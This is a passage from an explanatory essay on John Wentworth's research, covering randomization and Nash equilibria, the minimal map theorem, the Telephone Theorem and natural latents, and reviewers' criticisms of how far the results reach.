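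Choosing p for its payoff doesn't give the Nash strategy of 2/5 here either. It correctly gives 1/2, because this opponent follows a fixed rule that the agent can exploit. To get 2/5, we have to let the opponent respond to the probabilities themselves, but then the usual argument for the Nash strategy already applies and forgetting adds nothing. The two calculations can agree in symmetric games. In matching pennies, where the agent wins if two coins differ and the opponent wins if they match, both give 1/2.

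The example rules out only the simplest version of the proposal. Wentworth wrote that the rule didn't seem quite right in general, and that his main idea was to make throwing away information an action within the game. A different rule might still lead to Nash equilibria, but it would have to take payoffs into account.

In poker, a player who bets only on strong hands wins little, because everyone else folds, so good players also bluff. A commenter on *Counterfactual strategies* points out that the aim can't be to make strong and weak hands perfectly indistinguishable, because a player could do that by flipping a coin to decide whether to bet, which would waste the good cards.

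Outside zero-sum games, an agent may even want to be predictable. Kovařík and colleagues describe an investor, Alice, who can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her money. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first. If the simulation reveals the robot's actual move, there is an equilibrium in which both do better than if Alice walks away. If it reveals only the probability of each move, Bob is tempted to submit a robot that defects almost one time in six, about as often as Alice will tolerate. Her expected profit then no longer covers the cost of the simulation, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk away, so Bob loses out because his robot can hide its move.

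### Other routes to Nash equilibria

Nobody seems to have carried out Wentworth's proposed derivation. In a later post on decision theory, he suggested again that an agent might need to randomize to make itself independent of a copy. He also suspected that counterfactuals could be defined by throwing away information about the agent's behaviour and replacing it with other information, but he hadn't worked this out.

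Any such derivation would have to deal with an old puzzle about mixed strategies, which Gibbard discusses in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. In the game above, the opponent's Nash strategy is to play Left with probability 3/5. Top, Bottom and every mixture of them then give the agent 0.2 on average. The agent has no reason to prefer 2/5 to any other probability, except that the opponent could exploit the others.

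A different derivation already existed in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), where Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano sought a foundation for game theory in which other players are an ordinary part of an agent's environment. Their agents can consult an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask what it is about to output and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong, so the oracle answers some questions at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who use such an oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, with the randomness in their strategies coming from the oracle's answers. This achieved much of what Wentworth wanted from the copying game, without any forgetting. Demski had such oracles in mind when he questioned whether the two kinds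 of randomness are the same, and he considered the oracles basically unrealistic.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this approach to players who learn about each other by Bayesian updating. Under certain conditions, their strategies eventually come close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. But the paper finds no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to start with a Nash strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone whose opponent has usually played rock might sensibly choose paper. Some reflective oracles are also less unrealistic than they sound, because a program can approximate their answers with guesses that converge. However, all the players have to use the same oracle, which the paper concedes is hard to justify.

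## From relevant summaries to natural abstractions

Wentworth's posts on keeping and erasing information both followed from a post about abstraction. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (August 2019) describes abstraction as throwing away information about a system while still being able to answer some questions, or "queries", about it. A street map of New York omits potholes and building facades, but it still shows how far Times Square is from the Met. An agent that is part of the world has to abstract, because its map of the world must fit inside the world.

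The post lists problems that a theory of abstraction would have to solve. One is how to build a map of a system that answers a given set of queries and discards as much other information as possible. "Probability as Minimal Map", posted on 1 September, solves this for a single true/false query.

### The minimal map theorem

Suppose X is the data and Y is the target. A function f(X) is a relevance-preserving summary if P[Y|f(X)] = P[Y|X], meaning that the summary gives the same probabilities for Y as the full data. By the minimal map theorem, P[Y|X] is itself such a summary and can be computed from any other.

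Here P[Y|X] is a function of the data. For each value x it gives a distribution over Y, which we can call T(x). The proof is short:

1. Suppose we lose the data and remember only that T(X) = t. Every value of X that is still possible gives Y the distribution t, so their weighted average is also t. We therefore give Y the same probabilities as before the loss.
2. Let g(X) be any other relevance-preserving summary. Then T(x) = P[Y|X=x] = P[Y|g(X)=g(x)]. The last expression depends on x only through g(x), so g(x) is enough to compute T(x).

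Wentworth starts from a slightly different condition, I(Y;g(X)) = I(Y;X). This is equivalent, because the two sides differ by I(Y;X|g(X)), which is zero exactly when the data provide no information about Y beyond what g(X) provides.

T therefore has no more entropy than any other relevance-preserving summary, and any other smallest summary is a relabelling of T.

Statisticians have long called such summaries sufficient statistics, and they call the smallest one a minimal sufficient statistic. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4, and we flip it three times to find out which. There are eight possible sequences, but only the number of heads matters, because each head triples the odds in favor of 3/4 and each tail divides them by 3, regardless of order.

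| Heads in three flips | Number of sequences | P(higher bias), starting from 1/2 | P(higher bias), starting from 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/28 | 1/244 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/28 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 27/28 | 3/4 |

In either probability column, the four values correspond one-to-one with the four head counts. A record of the head count and the first flip would also preserve everything relevant, but it would be larger than necessary.

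The last two columns also illustrate an objection from a commenter on Wentworth's post. P[Y|X] is supposed to contain only the relevant information in X, yet it also depends on the prior, the probability we gave Y before seeing X. A final probability of 3/4 means two heads to someone who started at 1/2 and three heads to someone who started at 1/10. Wentworth said he basically accepted the complaint, but he had never meant to get rid of priors, "because a correct model shouldn't get rid of priors". The objection doesn't affect the theorem, since the eight sequences fall into the same four groups under both priors. It does weaken his suggestion that probabilities "directly represent information" even where there are no agents with beliefs, because something still has to supply the prior.

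### Keeping what matters far away

A theory of abstraction must also specify which queries matter. In *Public Static*, a summary of his work up to June 2020, Wentworth points out that if we choose queries to fit the map, anything counts as a map of anything. His solution was to keep the information relevant to things far away.

This idea took shape in *Abstraction 2020*, a sequence of 26 posts. The seventh, "How to Throw Away Information in Causal DAGs", uses causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects, with no loops. (DAG stands for "directed acyclic graph".) We pick a node Xᵢ and a neighbourhood around it, then replace Xᵢ with a function f(Xᵢ) that satisfies

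P[everything outside | f(Xᵢ)] = P[everything outside | Xᵢ].

This is the definition of a relevance-preserving summary, with everything outside the neighbourhood as the target Y. In a well-designed digital circuit, the exact voltage in a wire affects only its immediate surroundings, and distant components depend only on whether it counts as 0 or 1. We can therefore replace the voltage with that one bit.

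The nodes that receive arrows from Xᵢ still take a voltage as input, so we give them a standard one for each bit, such as the supply voltage for 1. They must all receive the same value. For example, suppose Xᵢ is −1, 0 or 1 and we keep only its square. When the square is 1, we can give the receiving nodes either −1 or 1, but we can't give −1 to one node and 1 to another.

The simplified graph no longer gives correct answers to questions about the neighbourhood, but it hasn't erased the local information in the 2019 sense, because the bit can still reveal a lot about the voltage in the next wire.

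*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) turns this operation into a general account of abstraction. An astronomer predicting the Sun's path can treat other stars as points, because only their total mass and position matter at that distance. For planning, a summary must also be enough to predict the effects of actions. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end separately if only the highway and arrival time matter from the first part of the trip.

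A commenter raised the problem of row hammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of computer memory can flip bits in adjacent rows. Normally a programmer can ignore the electric charges that store the bits, but row hammer makes those charges matter. The summary is therefore safe only while the effects of the physical details stay local, and an attacker may be able to make those effects spread.

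### The Telephone Theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (August 2021) compares the physical world to the children's game of Telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next and errors accumulate. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air, and each layer affects the next.

Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later ones, each depending on the past only through the message just before it. The information that Mₙ carries about M₀ can't increase from one step to the next or fall below zero, so it must level off until each step loses almost nothing. By the minimal map theorem, P[M₀|Mₙ] contains all the information Mₙ carries about M₀. Once that information has levelled off, this distribution must be nearly the same whether we compute it from one message or the next. Wentworth calls a quantity that is nearly the same when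 computed from successive messages a deterministic constraint, and concludes that only such constraints carry information over long distances.

For example, suppose a chain has four states in two closed groups, with a and b in one and c and d in the other. At each step the chain stays where it is with probability 3/4 and moves to the other state in its group with probability 1/4. If all four starting states are equally likely, the starting state has 2 bits of entropy. The current state carries 1.19 bits about the starting state after one step, 1.05 after two and 1.0007 after five. The remaining bit is the group label, which never changes. The label is therefore enough for predicting the distant future, although predicting the next step still requires the exact state.

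If we also give the chain a 1% chance of crossing to the other group at each step, the group label is no longer conserved, and all the information eventually disappears, though slowly. The current group carries 0.56 bits about the original group after ten steps and 0.013 bits after a hundred.

Information can also survive when no single copy is exact. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first, then two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error in every cut. The average length changes less and less from one generation to the next. If each cut adds an error with variance σ², the generations add σ²/2, σ²/4, σ²/8 and so on to the variance of the average. The total never exceeds σ², so the final generation is at least as informative about the original as a single direct copy.

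One commenter called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since it amounts to saying that a conditional distribution contains all the relevant information and that a decreasing quantity must level off. That is a fair description of the proof. The theorem is more useful as advice to look for conserved quantities, such as a gas's energy, because they are easier to find than full distributions over distant variables. But it doesn't give a general method for finding them.

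### Redundancy and natural latents

The Telephone Theorem gives a different summary for each way of dividing the world into layers. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (February 2022) looks for one summary that works for every division. Wentworth's example is a spinning gear, whose speed we can estimate from any small patch of its metal. The speed is redundant because we can still estimate it from the other patches if we lose any one of them.

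We test for redundancy by repeatedly picking one variable, throwing away its value and drawing a new one from its distribution given all the others. Suppose one variable is a coin flip and another is a written record of it. If the record is always correct, redrawing either one gives back the same value, so the result survives indefinitely. But almost nothing about the original flip survives a hundred redraws if the record is wrong 10% of the time. Wentworth argues that once we know everything that survives, distant parts of the system are independent, however we measure distance.

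He also considers many noisy measurements of one stick. Each round of redrawing the stick's length and then all the measurements shifts their average slightly. With 10,000 measurements, the average typically drifts by about a tenth of one measurement's error in 50 rounds, but after enough rounds it retains no information about the original length. That information lasts forever only if there are infinitely many measurements.

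Wentworth later worked with David Lorell on natural latents. A latent is a variable that we don't observe but use to explain what we do observe. In the exact case, a natural latent L for two observations X₁ and X₂ meets two conditions:

- X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know L.
- We can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The coin's unknown bias comes very close if X₁ and X₂ are separate batches of many flips. We can almost certainly identify the bias from either batch, and once we know it, one batch gives no more information about the other.

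These conditions explain why two minds might share a concept. Suppose another mind uses a different variable, K, that also makes X₁ and X₂ independent. When K is fixed, the value of L computed from X₁ must still always match the one computed from X₂, even though X₁ and X₂ are now independent. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so K determines L. Any mind that explains the observations with such a variable therefore already has the information in L.

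This supports part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that low-dimensional summaries capture the information about the world that is relevant at a distance, and that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. Wentworth cares about the hypothesis because an AI that shared people's concepts would be easier to understand and to direct towards human goals. But the argument assumes that both minds assign the same probabilities to the same X₁ and X₂, and that a natural latent exists.

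*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers. The work it lists includes Wentworth and Lorell's "Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies" (2025) and Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation: a theory of concepts". Real data rarely meet the exact conditions, so it matters whether the results also hold approximately. In May 2025, a post offered a bounty of $500 + $500 for settling whether an approximately deterministic "maximal redund" always exists. This is roughly a single variable containing all the information that each part of a system reveals by itself. We can combine all such information into one variable in the exact case, but the errors might add up in the approximate case.

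### What the theorems leave out

In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed review in which they wrote out a full proof of the Telephone Theorem and criticized how Wentworth had used it. He had cited the theorem as evidence that distant parts of a system interact through low-dimensional summaries, but it doesn't limit the size of a summary. If every player in a game of telephone repeats a million-bit message perfectly, all million bits survive.

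In the redundancy post, Wentworth had called the claim about low-dimensional summaries "basically proven", while admitting that he hadn't yet dealt with their dimension. He told the reviewers that he had been "a bit overexcited". He had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that there would be few deterministic constraints, and he now thought this was arguably false in general.

The reviewers also objected to the theorems' reliance on infinite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it, but noise would wipe out information about the speed long before it reached another galaxy, so the speed doesn't count as an abstraction in the limit. The chain with a 1% leak has the same problem. The group label is useful for dozens of steps, but no information about it remains in the theorem's limit. Wentworth agreed and said that finite cases had been a major focus of his recent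 work.

Nate Soares had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he reached the same objection after questioning Wentworth for much of a 36-hour journey. He wanted to know how a theorem about infinitely many variables could apply to the concept of a window, since there are only finitely many windows. He had also found an example in which the mutual information in the infinite case differs from the limit of the finite cases, so the theorem might not hold even approximately for large finite systems. Soares still liked the research direction but thought Wentworth had oversold his results. Wentworth replied that he had been unusually confident in the mathematics when they talked, and that he had "definitely underestimated" how hard the finite case would be.

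There was less agreement about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share information. But we can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and these quantities may share none. Whether the system contains any redundant information depends on how we describe it. Wentworth answered that physics is local, which favours dividing the world into small regions of space and time. One reviewer was unconvinced, because physicists use centres of mass all the time.

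Another gap is that mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to extract the information. A scrambled copy of a message may contain all its information yet be practically impossible to unscramble. Two minds could therefore have the same information without either being able to understand the other's concepts. Wentworth said his main subject for the past month had been how minds represent abstractions.

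The reviewers also worried that nobody had run a major experiment on the hypothesis, although Wentworth had developed the theory to test it. His attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, "basically did not work". A test on an image-generating network had gone well, but he hadn't written it up.

### How much came from the 2019 post

This research appears to draw more on "Probability as Minimal Map" than on *How to Throw Away Information*, although the 2020 post on causal graphs has almost the same title as the latter. The causal-graph post refers readers to "Probability as Minimal Map" for a fuller explanation of its method. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* and *Public Static* both use the minimal map theorem to find the smallest summary, and the proof in *The Telephone Theorem* uses a lemma from it. None of these posts mentions *How to Throw Away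 Information* by name, and *Abstraction 2020* doesn't include it.

GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the later posts that link to a given post. It shows dozens for *The Telephone Theorem*, the latest from December 2025, but none for *How to Throw Away Information*. This is only weak evidence, since the site may have dropped a list, but it fits the references in the posts themselves.

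The later work keeps whatever X reveals about a distant Y and does not need an S that is independent of Y. The closest resemblance is in the redundancy post, where redrawing a variable given the others is similar to using the random entries in cousin_it's list. However, Wentworth wrote that he came to redrawing after noticing that the Telephone Theorem required redundancy.

Both lines of work began with *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* and the discussion under it, and Wentworth posted the minimal map theorem and the erasure problem four days apart. The theorem became the basis of his work on abstraction, while erasure was a side project directed at decision theory. He might have reached natural latents the same way even if he had never written the erasure post.
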